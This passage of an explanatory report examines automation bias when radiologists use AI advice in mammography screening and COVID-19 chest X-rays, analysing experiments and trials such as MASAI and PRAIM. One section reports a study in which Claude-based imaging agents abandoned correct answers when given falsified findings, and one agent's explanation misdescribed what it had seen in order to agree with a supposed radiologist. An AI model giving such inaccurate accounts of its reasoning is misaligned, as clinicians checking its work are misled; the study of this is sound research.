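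The scores on the marks may also have affected readers' decisions. On the normal mammogram that AuntMinnie shows, two of the marks had scores of 35% and the third only 10%. The researchers count these as false-positive advice because the tool displayed them, but a radiologist could reasonably take a score of 10% to mean that the spot is probably harmless. Some readers who appeared to reject the tool's advice may therefore have been following it. If so, low scores made readers less likely to recall the woman, just as missing marks did.

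Experience probably made a difference as well. The Nottingham readers had seen years of screening mammograms, whereas the inexperienced Cologne readers were the most drawn to categories that were too high. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found the same pattern in scans of the brain's blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with false AI marks as unremarkable when they read them without AI, but only 23% when they could see the marks. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings. Radiologists may therefore learn to dismiss false marks with practice, and it would be risky to assume that beginners can do so.

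Experience protected readers much less when the AI failed to mark a cancer. The Nottingham readers were highly experienced and still missed almost half of the cancers they had caught alone. Taib and colleagues note that these readers had little experience of using AI, so long use of the tool cannot explain their reaction. Readers using CAD may have learned over time to treat an unmarked image as safe, but the Nottingham readers seem to have done something similar almost at once.

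### Fixed order, ten readers and 60 chosen images

Every reader saw the mammograms first without AI and then with it. Both main results reflect readers recalling fewer women in the second round, which the order alone could have caused. If readers had become less willing to recall anyone, perhaps because they remembered recalling so many the first time, sensitivity would have fallen and specificity would have risen without any influence from the tool.

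This could explain part of the result but probably not all of it. Recalls fell by 18 percentage points among healthy women whose mammograms the tool wrongly marked and by 32 points among women whose cancers it missed. A uniform reluctance to recall might account for the first fall and a little over half of the second. It would not readily explain why readers' fixations changed only when the tool was wrong. Memory of the images is also unlikely to have caused the missed cancers, since a reader who remembered a tumour after six weeks would be more likely to find it again. Having half of the readers start with AI would have removed much of the doubt.

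The study had only ten readers, but they seem to have been consistent. AuntMinnie reports a p-value of 0.002 for the fall in sensitivity. If the researchers' statistical test compared the ten readers' scores, that is the lowest p-value possible with ten people, and it occurs only when all ten change in the same direction. The images are a greater source of uncertainty, because the result depends on 14 missed cancers and one company's software. Another 14 cancers might have been easier or harder to spot.

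Two-thirds of the women in the set also had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in an ordinary screening programme. The researchers had deliberately included so many of the tool's errors that it caught only 65% of the cancers and cleared only 30% of the healthy women. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a higher share of cancers may subconsciously change how readily radiologists recall women. This may be one reason the Nottingham readers, working alone, recalled nearly eight in ten of the healthy women whose images the tool had falsely marked.

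Taib and colleagues say that their study should mainly inform the design of later ones, and they list the small number of correctly unmarked images among its limitations. There were only six such images, so the study provides little evidence about the most common situation in screening, in which the software leaves a healthy woman's mammogram unmarked.

### Planted errors compared with real ones

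The very experienced Cologne readers were 37 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice. On cancers the AI missed, the Nottingham readers' sensitivity was 32 points lower with the wrong advice than with no advice, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Planting errors lets researchers attach wrong advice to any image. They could show half of the readers a correct category for a mammogram and the other half an incorrect one, which would separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the image. This is impossible with real errors, because the software makes them on particular images, often ones that are also hard for people, such as those showing a faint tumour or a harmless lump that looks like cancer. The unaided specificity of 21% in Nottingham shows how far the tool and the readers had difficulty with the same images.

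Planted errors may differ from the mistakes real software makes. An experiment will make radiologists look more careful than they are if the suggested category is so absurd that even a trusting one notices, and less careful if the errors are more plausible than a real system's. The Nottingham study avoids this problem, so it is the better guide to how experienced readers respond when current software misses a cancer.

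The AI advice was wrong unrealistically often, even where the errors were real. It was wrong on 47% of the Nottingham images and 30% of the Cologne test set. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes both results as "signals", findings that suggest a hypothesis for better studies to test. That seems right for the size of the effects, and wrong advice would affect far fewer women in ordinary screening. Frequent errors might also have made readers suspicious of the tool, but the Nottingham readers still missed cancers that it had not marked.

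### Proposed remedies

Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers can often dismiss false marks. They also say this should not increase the number of marks, because more marks were associated with longer reading times. Meeting both aims requires a more accurate tool, because simply lowering the threshold for marking tissue will mark more healthy tissue as well as more cancers.

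After the Cologne study, Dratsch suggested showing radiologists the software's confidence level, teaching them how it produces its results and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. The Nottingham results point to a gap in the first suggestion, because the Lunit tool showed scores only next to its marks. It did not mark tumours that scored below 10, so readers saw no confidence level for the tool's finding that nothing was there.

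The journal published editorials with both studies. In a 2023 editorial, Pascal Baltzer of the Medical University of Vienna recommended continuous training, regular feedback on radiologists' performance, and transparent, properly validated algorithms. He also suggested using AI in the background to sort mammograms, so that radiologists would not see its assessments.

In 2026, Paola Clauser, from the same university, called for research into how automation bias arises and for particular care with trainees. She also warned that experienced radiologists who are used to a good system may overlook a decline in its performance after an update to the software or the mammography machine. She proposed that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of images that represents its own patients.

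Such tests would catch a tool that had become worse, but the Nottingham readers struggled with the ordinary errors of a working product. In the second 2026 editorial, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston come closer to addressing that problem. They argue that researchers should evaluate the whole diagnostic system, including the radiologist, in a range of real clinics as people gain experience with the tools.

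Pesapane's simpler advice to trainees is to form their own opinion before opening the AI's output, and to write a line whenever they overrule it or change their reading because of it. Neither experiment tested these habits, but the written record would be useful whatever its effect on bias, because it would give a hospital the radiologist's unaided reading, at least for cases where the radiologist and the software disagreed. The Cologne study lacked unaided readings.

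### An AI agent given false findings

AI agents, which are language models that can call on other programs, can also follow wrong advice. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) asked agents built on four Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Each agent first answered from the image alone, then answered again after the researchers gave it a false finding that contradicted the correct answer.

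The false finding came either from an image-analysis tool that the agent could choose to use or from a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The researchers counted how often agents abandoned correct answers, which is the over-reliance rate used for clinicians. Claude Opus 5 did so in one of 13 cases when the finding came from the tool and in ten of 13 when it came from the supposed radiologist. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, abandoned more than 80% of its correct answers in both conditions.

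The agent requested the tool's finding and received it as data, whereas the radiologist's opinion came unrequested in ordinary prose, so the word "radiologist" may not explain the difference. The study also covered only 20 of a planned 251 questions.

The agents' explanations almost never mentioned a conflict with the false finding, which is worrying for any clinician who has to check their work. In one case, Opus 5 first described a normally curved diaphragm, then reported that the curve was missing and that it agreed with the radiologist. Someone who read only the final explanation would have thought the agent had seen this in the image.

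## AI advice in working breast screening programmes

Screening programmes have also tried AI advice in screening hundreds of thousands of women. These studies used the images that came in, with no planted errors, so they show how women fare when AI advice becomes part of ordinary screening. They show less about how radiologists use the advice, because most did not record what each radiologist would have decided without it.

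### How MASAI sent mammograms to one reader or two

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial that compared AI-supported reading with standard double reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods, and the researchers analysed results for 105,915. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

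In the AI group, the process had four steps:

1. After the radiographer had taken the images, a commercial system called Transpara rated the woman's whole examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer.
2. Examinations with a score of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two.
3. The radiologists could see the score for every examination. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also see marks on the suspicious places.
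4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman.

If Transpara gave a cancer a low score, the examination had only one reader, who also saw a number suggesting that cancer was unlikely.

The researchers thought single reading might lower the number of cancers detected. According to Healthcare in Europe, they set a minimum for the AI group of more than three cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the programme's usual five. The detection rate was in fact higher with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women it was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among all the women, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51).

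AI also reduced the radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44.2%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. If workload here means only the number of readings, about 12% of examinations in the AI group had two readers.

The false-positive rate was almost the same in both groups (ratio 1.01). The recall rate was 8% higher in the AI group, which could be chance. Radiologists in the AI group detected 53 more invasive cancers, mainly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and 23 more in situ cancers. Some of these very early in situ cancers would never harm the woman, so finding more of them is not always a benefit. But about half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade, the kind more likely to become invasive.

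### What MASAI found about interval cancers

A higher detection rate does not prove that women are better off, so MASAI's main outcome was the number of women who had an interval cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reported the result.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
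|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Gommers and colleagues concluded that AI-supported reading was non-inferior.

Non-inferiority means that a method is not worse by more than an amount chosen in advance. This is a reasonable standard when the method has another advantage, which here is saving radiologists' time. The MASAI trial used a margin of 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval had to be below 1.20. It was 1.18. The trial therefore narrowly ruled out an increase of 20% or more, but it did not rule out an increase of 10% or 15%.

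ecancer, a cancer news site, reported that AI-supported mammography "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening. The 12% comes from the ratio of 0.88. But the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial did not establish a reduction. If AI made no difference at all, chance would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten (p = 0.41). The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

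The absolute numbers are small. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than 2 centimetres or more advanced (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues present these figures only descriptively.

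A larger trial could settle whether the reduction is real. In February 2025 the British government announced one called EDITH, which is planned to include almost 700,000 women. If a trial of that size split the women equally and found the same interval cancer rates as MASAI, its confidence interval would run from about 0.78 to 0.99, which would barely establish a reduction.

### Why sensitivity rose more than interval cancers fell

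The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it needs careful reading. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers that radiologists detected at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published figures imply these totals:

| | Detected at screening | Interval cancers | Total | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-supported reading | 338 | 82 | 420 | 80.5% |
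| Standard double reading | 262 | 93 | 355 | 73.8% |

Two random groups of the same size should develop about the same number of cancers, but radiologists found 65 more in the AI group. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screen, and AI helped radiologists find them earlier. Others might never have caused symptoms. The AI group may also have had more cancers by chance.

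If the AI group had had 355 cancers in total, as the other group did, and 82 of them were still interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 77%. So about half of the improvement depends on the extra cancers. The women's next screen, when the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find, will make it clearer whether finding those extra cancers helped them.

MASAI gives no rate of over-reliance or under-reliance, because the radiologists who saw the AI scores did not also read the same images without them. The trial measured the combined effect of single reading, scores and marks. Its 82 interval cancers would include any that a radiologist dismissed because of a low score, but the totals do not separate these from tumours that were not visible on the mammogram.

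### PRAIM's normal tag and safety net

PRAIM, a German study, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). In German programmes, two radiologists read each examination, a system known as double reading. If either is suspicious, a consensus conference with at least one senior colleague decides whether to recall the woman. The study kept this system and let radiologists choose, for each examination, whether to use an AI-supported viewer made by Vara, a company listed among the authors' affiliations.

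The viewer gave two kinds of advice at different times. It tagged the least suspicious examinations, a little over half of the total, as "normal" in the worklist, so radiologists saw this advice before they looked at the images. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it used a "safety net", which alerted radiologists only after they had read the images and judged the examination unsuspicious. The alert showed where the software had detected possible cancer, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it.

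The safety net therefore could not bias the radiologist's first opinion with a false mark. Unlike MASAI, it also recorded what radiologists did when the software contradicted a judgement they had already made.

| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Software rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist judged it unsuspicious and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
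| Woman was recalled | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, or 52%. Half of the women whose alerts were accepted were still not recalled. Of those who were recalled, 38% had cancer, compared with about 15% of all recalled women in the study. Radiologists who reconsidered because of an alert therefore chose well which women to recall.

Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers "would have been missed otherwise". That is probably true of many of them, but each examination had two readers, and the other reader might have noticed the cancer. The alerts could therefore have led to fewer than 204 extra detections.

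Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were right. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting them could have spared women unnecessary tests or lost a chance to find cancer early. If only 2% of the women concerned had cancer, 23 cancers would have been missed. The researchers plan to look for missed cancers during two to three years of follow-up, and under-reliance can't be estimated until then.

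### Did the "normal" tag make radiologists miss cancers?

The tag is the riskier of the two features, because it reassures radiologists before they look at the mammogram. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that it may usefully "exploit automation bias" by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, but the same bias could make them overlook a tumour.

The software also rated the examinations in the control group, which makes a rough comparison possible:

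| Examinations that the software rated normal | At least one reader used the AI viewer | Neither reader used it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled, per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers detected, per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists detected 20 cancers in the first group, compared with about 36 expected at the control group's rate. This is only weak evidence that they over-relied on false-negative advice, because the counts are so small that chance could explain most of the difference. Radiologists with the AI viewer were also no less willing to recall women whose examinations carried the tag, which counts against the idea that the tag made them less vigilant.

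Radiologists' choice of viewer could also have produced the gap. Displaying annotations at a consensus conference was easier if everyone had used the same viewer, so a radiologist who saw something suspicious had a reason to switch to the ordinary one. Such switches would have moved cancers out of the AI group.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The tag is partly meant to speed up reading, and most of the tagged examinations were probably easier to read. The study did not measure reading times in the control group, so it is unclear whether the tag also made radiologists less careful.

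### How the researchers dealt with radiologists choosing their own viewer

Radiologists could choose which viewer to use. Some used the AI viewer to read all the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The control group therefore had a larger share of suspicious examinations, and the researchers had to abandon their original analysis plan.

They used a method called overlap weighting instead. It starts with a propensity score, *e*, the estimated probability that an examination ends up in the AI group. Here the score depended on which radiologists read the examination and whether the software had rated it normal. The weights are then

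AI group: 1 − *e*  control group: *e*.

An examination that had a 95% chance of being in the AI group, and was in it, is weighted at only 0.05 because very few control examinations resemble it. An examination with a 50% chance is weighted at 0.5 in either group. The result mostly reflects radiologists who used both viewers on similar examinations.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
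| Cancers detected, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After weighting, the cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 2.5% lower, which could be due to chance. The recall result depends heavily on the weighting, because the unweighted rate was clearly higher with AI.

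PRAIM's propensity score adjustment seems sound. It recovered the right answer in a simulation with the same kind of bias. The researchers also tested it on a "placebo" intervention that should have had no effect, and found almost none (0.8%). But the propensity score did not include what radiologists saw in the images before deciding which viewer to use, so PRAIM is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

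The extra cancers found in PRAIM also differed from those in MASAI. Radiologists using AI found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of the extra cancers were in situ. The detection rate for invasive cancer was 7.8% higher with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. PRAIM therefore raises a stronger concern than MASAI that AI leads radiologists to detect cancers that would never have become dangerous.

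### Stockholm's consensus meetings and findings flagged only by AI

Under-reliance is easier to look for when a programme records whether a radiologist or the AI raised the suspicion. ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 54,991 women in Stockholm, used AI as an independent third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. Any examination with an AI score above a set level went to a consensus discussion, even if both radiologists had cleared it.

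This arrangement protected the radiologists' first readings from automation bias. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, in the study's main analysis, one radiologist plus AI detected at least as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). But the AI's findings could help a woman only if the people in the consensus discussion took them seriously.

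AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports what happened to each kind of finding. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Who flagged the examination | Recalled after consensus | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers detected per 1,000 flagged examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
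| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

More than 95% of findings that only the AI had flagged were dismissed in consensus discussions. Women were recalled three times as often when the suspicion came from a single radiologist instead of the AI, but those recalls were much less likely to reveal cancer. Invasive cancer was diagnosed after 13% of AI-only recalls and 3.07% of single-radiologist recalls, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

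This looks like under-reliance, because radiologists seem to have required stronger evidence to recall a woman when the AI had flagged her examination than when a colleague had. If they had applied the same threshold to both, the two kinds of recall might be expected to reveal cancer about equally often.

But the figures cover only the women who were recalled, so they can't show whether the consensus group relied too little on the AI when it dismissed the others. Suppose the AI flagged a few obvious tumours and many harmless spots. A group that recalled only the women with obvious tumours would produce the same pattern without missing any cancers. To find out whether cancers were missed, researchers need to know how many of the dismissed women later had an interval cancer. According to AuntMinnie, the ScreenTrustCAD team planned to check this once enough time had passed.

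British data suggest that AI could help screening programmes find more cancers. In *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, an AI system flagged 41.2% of the past screening examinations that had preceded an interval cancer. That figure is an upper limit on the share of these cancers that the flags could have helped detect, because some tumours may have been too faint for a radiologist to confirm. A consensus group would have dismissed those as well.

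### How reader bias changes the benefit of each workflow

The effect of automation bias also depends on whose judgement the AI displaces. In 2024, researchers from BRAIx, an Australian programme that develops its own AI for reading mammograms, simulated this with 149,105 past screening examinations from Victoria. Two readers there assess each examination, and a third settles disagreements.

The researchers first calculated how each workflow would perform if AI had no influence on the radiologists. Then they made the simulated radiologists change their minds in up to half of their disagreements with the AI. In one version, the radiologists switched only when the AI was right, and in another only when it was wrong. In a third, representing automation bias, they switched whether the AI was right or wrong.

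| Workflow | Sensitivity without influence | Specificity without influence | Effect of switching regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers and a third for disagreements | 79.8% | 96.0% | No AI |
| One radiologist | 66.3% | 95.6% | Improves towards the AI's own 75.0% sensitivity |
| AI replaces one of the first two readers | 82.3% | 96.3% | Worse than current practice above about 30% switching |
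| AI decides the clearest cases alone | 81.7% | 96.6% | Gets worse as switching increases |
| AI sends 90% of examinations to one reader | 77.2% | 95.7% | Little change |

Automation bias improves the results of a single average radiologist because the AI is the better reader. It does most harm to the third reader, who settles disagreements. In Victoria, third readers had a sensitivity of 97.5% on the difficult cases that reached them, so copying an AI with a sensitivity of 75.0% would make them dismiss cancers they would otherwise catch. This is an argument for hiding the AI's result from third readers.

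The last workflow resembles MASAI and had the widest range of outcomes. If radiologists switched only when the AI was right, switching 15% of the time was enough to match current practice. If they switched only when it was wrong, sensitivity could fall to about 73%.

In the model, where AI had no influence on radiologists, sending most examinations to one reader lowered sensitivity, but in MASAI sensitivity rose. The systems and programmes differ, but the contrast suggests that the AI's scores and marks improved the Swedish radiologists' decisions enough to more than offset the loss of most second readings.

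In the model, radiologists are as likely to change their minds about an obvious tumour as about a doubtful shadow, but real radiologists are probably easiest to persuade when they are unsure. The model also leaves out the effect of sorting on radiologists' expectations. A radiologist who knows that a pile of mammograms contains almost no cancers may look less carefully, whatever the score on each one.

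### Combining independent judgements instead of giving advice

Berger and colleagues propose a more independent method, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree. The human and the AI each judge the case without knowing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. Otherwise, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

The researchers tested the tree on the same ten datasets that showed how rarely people accept correct advice. They used it to combine the answers people had given without AI with the AI's answers, so nobody actually worked this way. In all ten datasets, the combined answers were more accurate than those of people who had received advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

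The reason lies in the disagreements. In both approaches,

accuracy = share where both are right + (share where only the human is right × chance of rejecting the AI's answer) + (share where only the AI is right × chance of accepting it).

The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, compared with 34% for people who received advice. But when the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer in 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people who received advice.

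The invented radiologist from the start of this report reads 100 images. Both the radiologist and the AI are right on 70, only the radiologist is right on 10, and only the AI is right on 15. At the rates Berger and colleagues found, the radiologist would get 70 + 8 + 5.1 = 83.1 images right with AI advice. The tree would get 70 + 4.7 + 10.7 = 85.4 right, but would need a second reading of 25 images.

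The tree does better only because the AI is right more often than the human when they disagree. It is worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Of the ten images that only the radiologist reads correctly, the tree gets about five wrong, compared with two when the radiologist receives the AI's advice. The second person often makes the same mistake as the AI because the same cases are hard for both.

ScreenTrustCAD is the closest real test in breast screening of whether independent first readings solve under-reliance on AI. The AI and the radiologists judged independently, but the consensus group knew about the AI's findings and dismissed nearly all of those that no radiologist shared. Independent first readings do not solve under-reliance if the people who make the final decision can still discount the AI.

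### Why large losses in experiments coexist with good trial results

When the tool failed to mark cancers that experienced readers in Nottingham had caught without it, the readers missed nearly half of them. Wrong advice also had large effects in Cologne. Both results are compatible with MASAI and PRAIM, mainly because the experimenters made wrong advice common, whereas it is rare in screening.

Few screened women have breast cancer, and the AI rates only a few of those cancers as normal. In PRAIM's control group, radiologists detected 1,202 cancers, of which the software had rated 25 (2%) as normal. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports a similar result from a Norwegian simulation, in which leaving about 70% of the human reading to AI would have missed only 2.7% of the cancers that screening detected.

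Suppose a programme like PRAIM would detect 1,000 cancers without AI. The AI would tag about 21 of them as "normal". If radiologists relied on the tag as heavily as the Nottingham readers relied on missing marks, they would miss about 45% of the 21, or nine cancers. PRAIM's estimate of the overall gain was 176 extra cancers per 1,000, with a confidence interval from 57 to 308. A loss of nine would be too small to detect in an estimate that uncertain.

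The true loss could be larger than nine. The software gave neither a tag nor an alert to about 40% of examinations, including some with cancer. A radiologist who has cleared such an examination and sees no alert may feel reassured, as readers using older software were when it left an image unmarked. PRAIM's published figures do not show how many cancers radiologists missed in this way.

The gains are large because the software flags many cancers that a radiologist has overlooked. In PRAIM, 204 cancers were diagnosed after radiologists accepted an alert, 12% of all cancers detected in the AI group. Experiments that focus on wrong advice measure the losses closely but leave out most of these gains.

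Experiments may also exaggerate the losses, because radiologists behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 past examinations, half of them from women with cancer. When the same examinations had come up in ordinary screening, the radiologists had flagged 34% of them, with a sensitivity of 64%. In the test, they flagged 59% without AI, with a sensitivity of 84%, and 46% with AI, with a sensitivity of 78%. The test had made them unusually suspicious, and the AI advice partly reversed that. Some of the cancers that readers in Nottingham missed because of AI may likewise be ones they would have missed in ordinary screening.

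Second readers also offer some protection against wrong advice, though less than it might seem. In 59% of the AI group's examinations in PRAIM, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, so the other could catch a cancer that the software had tagged as normal. But in MASAI, sensitivity rose even though most examinations had a single reader. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study in a single-reader programme, detection was 13.8% higher with AI, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Since results improved without a second reader, much of the benefit must come from good advice.

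These results are averages, so some women may still have had a cancer missed because a radiologist trusted the software. The MASAI team is now looking for such cases. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told AuntMinnie (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*) that her team will run the same software on the control group's mammograms. The team can then compare radiologists who saw a low score with those who read equally low-scoring examinations without seeing the score. If the radiologists who saw the score missed more cancers, the likely cause will be the low scores or the loss of the second reader. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the earlier mammogram.

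## COVID-19 advice on chest X-rays

The breast screening studies used software trained to find breast cancer. Training similar software for COVID-19 was difficult in early 2020 because there were few X-rays of the disease. One American hospital system gave its doctors software that recognised pneumonia of any kind and asked them how they used it. Many research groups instead trained new software on whatever COVID-19 X-rays they could collect, and much of it learned to recognise things that had nothing to do with the lungs.

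### A pneumonia tool in two emergency departments

UC San Diego Health put an AI tool into its two emergency departments on 25 March 2020. Carlile, Hurt and colleagues describe the tool and how doctors responded to it in *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (2020). Radiologists at the university had developed the software in late 2019. The hospital got it running in ten days with computing donated by Amazon, according to UC San Diego Health's *Artificial Intelligence Enables Rapid COVID-19 Lung Imaging Analysis* (2020).

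The software was a neural network trained on 25,684 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all taken before the pandemic. For each pixel, it estimated the probability of consolidation, which is lung tissue filled with fluid instead of air. It took about four minutes to produce a heatmap of these estimates, which it displayed beside the ordinary X-ray. It did not name a disease. UC San Diego Health stressed that its doctors were not diagnosing COVID-19 from the images and that a radiologist's formal reading still guided each patient's care.

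The radiologist's final reading could come hours later. Carlile and colleagues note that only 27% of American academic hospitals have a senior radiologist on site overnight to give it. Until it arrives, emergency doctors rely on their own reading, often while tired and switching between patients. The tool therefore advised doctors who were less expert at reading X-rays than the radiologists in the mammography studies were at reading mammograms.

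During development, the software had an area under the curve of 0.854. This is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its sensitivity was 82.8% and its specificity 72.6% at the threshold that maximises sensitivity + specificity − 1, the formula Povyakalo and colleagues used to measure the skill of mammogram readers. Choosing a threshold this way weights the two error rates equally, even if healthy patients outnumber ill ones ten to one.

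### What the doctors said they did

Between 8 April and 9 May 2020, research assistants contacted emergency doctors remotely during their shifts and asked three short questions about an X-ray they had just dealt with. They collected 202 answers from 45 doctors, covering about 11% of the X-rays that the software analysed in that month. In nearly nine answers out of ten, the doctor found the tool easy to use. In 41 answers, or 20%, the doctor said that it had contributed to a decision. Doctors could name more than one kind of decision:

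| Decision the advice contributed to | Answers |
|---|---|
| Treatment plan | 12 |
| Further tests | 11 |
| Time spent in the department | 11 |
| Final diagnosis | 6 |
| Admission or discharge | 4 |
| Something else | 9 |

Doctors in training were more likely than senior doctors to say the advice had contributed (26% against 17%), but a gap of that size could be due to chance.

The survey did not record the direction of the advice's influence. "Further tests" covered ordering either more or fewer, and a patient's time in the department could have become longer or shorter.

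More seriously, the survey did not record whether the advice was right. Each of the 41 answers could describe a doctor who spotted a pneumonia thanks to the software or one misled by a false patch of colour. In each of the other 161, the doctor may already have agreed with the software, correctly dismissed it, or ignored a real pneumonia. We therefore cannot calculate a rate of over-reliance or under-reliance from the survey. Later experiments that deliberately included wrong advice could at least try to do so.

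Carlile and colleagues report some apparent successes. Several doctors said they had ordered PCR tests for COVID-19 because of the AI, and that some came back positive, so the patients went into quarantine. Others said the software had highlighted subtle consolidation that they had missed. UC San Diego Health describes one patient who had no symptoms of COVID-19 and had an X-ray for another reason. The software showed signs of early pneumonia, a radiologist confirmed them, and the patient tested positive for the virus. Christopher Longhurst, the hospital's chief information officer, said there would have been no reason to test this patient without the AI.

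That may be true, but the radiologist also saw the pneumonia, and the routine reading might have led to the same test a little later. Extra testing during an outbreak will also find some infections whatever prompts it. No one published how many tests ordered because of the AI came back negative, or how many infected patients doctors did not test because the heatmap looked clear.

Doctors were also free to decline, and Carlile and colleagues acknowledged that those who responded may have been keener on new technology than other doctors, or more critical of it. They called the study hypothesis-generating and said they would follow it with a randomised trial.

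They also argue that showing a heatmap instead of a single number made doctors interpret the X-ray independently. The display alone could not ensure that, because a doctor could open the heatmap first. The four-minute wait may have done more to encourage unaided reading, but the survey had no question about what doctors thought before they saw the heatmap.

### How often a flag was right

The published accuracy figures give a rough idea of how good the advice was. If 100 of 1,000 patients X-rayed have pneumonia, a sensitivity of 82.8% means the software flags 83 of them and misses 17. At a specificity of 72.6%, it also flags 247 of the 900 patients without pneumonia, so only 83 of its 330 flags, or about one in four, are correct.

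The answer changes with the number of patients who are ill:

| Patients with pneumonia per 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged patients with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41 | 260 | 14% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 83 | 247 | 25% | 2.6% |
| 300 | 248 | 192 | 56% | 9.2% |

As an outbreak grows, the software's flags become more likely to be right and its clear heatmaps more likely to be wrong. A doctor who learned to trust clear heatmaps when cases were few would trust them too much when cases were common, even though the software had not changed.

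An AI flag that is right one time in four can still justify a swab if there are enough tests, but it would be a poor reason to start treatment or put the patient on a ward with infected people. Most of the reported successes in San Diego involved testing, where a false alarm does the least harm.

These sums simplify what doctors saw. The heatmap used different colours for different probabilities, so each doctor had to decide how much colour counted as a warning. The sums also concern pneumonia in general. If half of the 100 patients with pneumonia had COVID-19, only about one flagged patient in eight would have the virus. Some infected patients also have normal X-rays. AlNuaimi and AlKetbi (2022), in *The role of artificial intelligence in plain chest radiographs interpretation*, cite a study in which about 69% of patients admitted with COVID-19 had an abnormal X-ray. Even if the San Diego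 software recognised COVID-19 pneumonia as well as it recognised other kinds, it would flag only about 57% of patients admitted with COVID-19.

Carlile and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 81.6%, which fits their sensitivity and specificity only if about 88% of the test X-rays showed pneumonia. If the sensitivity and specificity were accidentally swapped, the share would be about 12%, which seems more likely. In that case, about one in three flagged X-rays would show pneumonia, but the software would miss 27 of every 100 pneumonias instead of 17.

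### Detectors that learned the wrong thing

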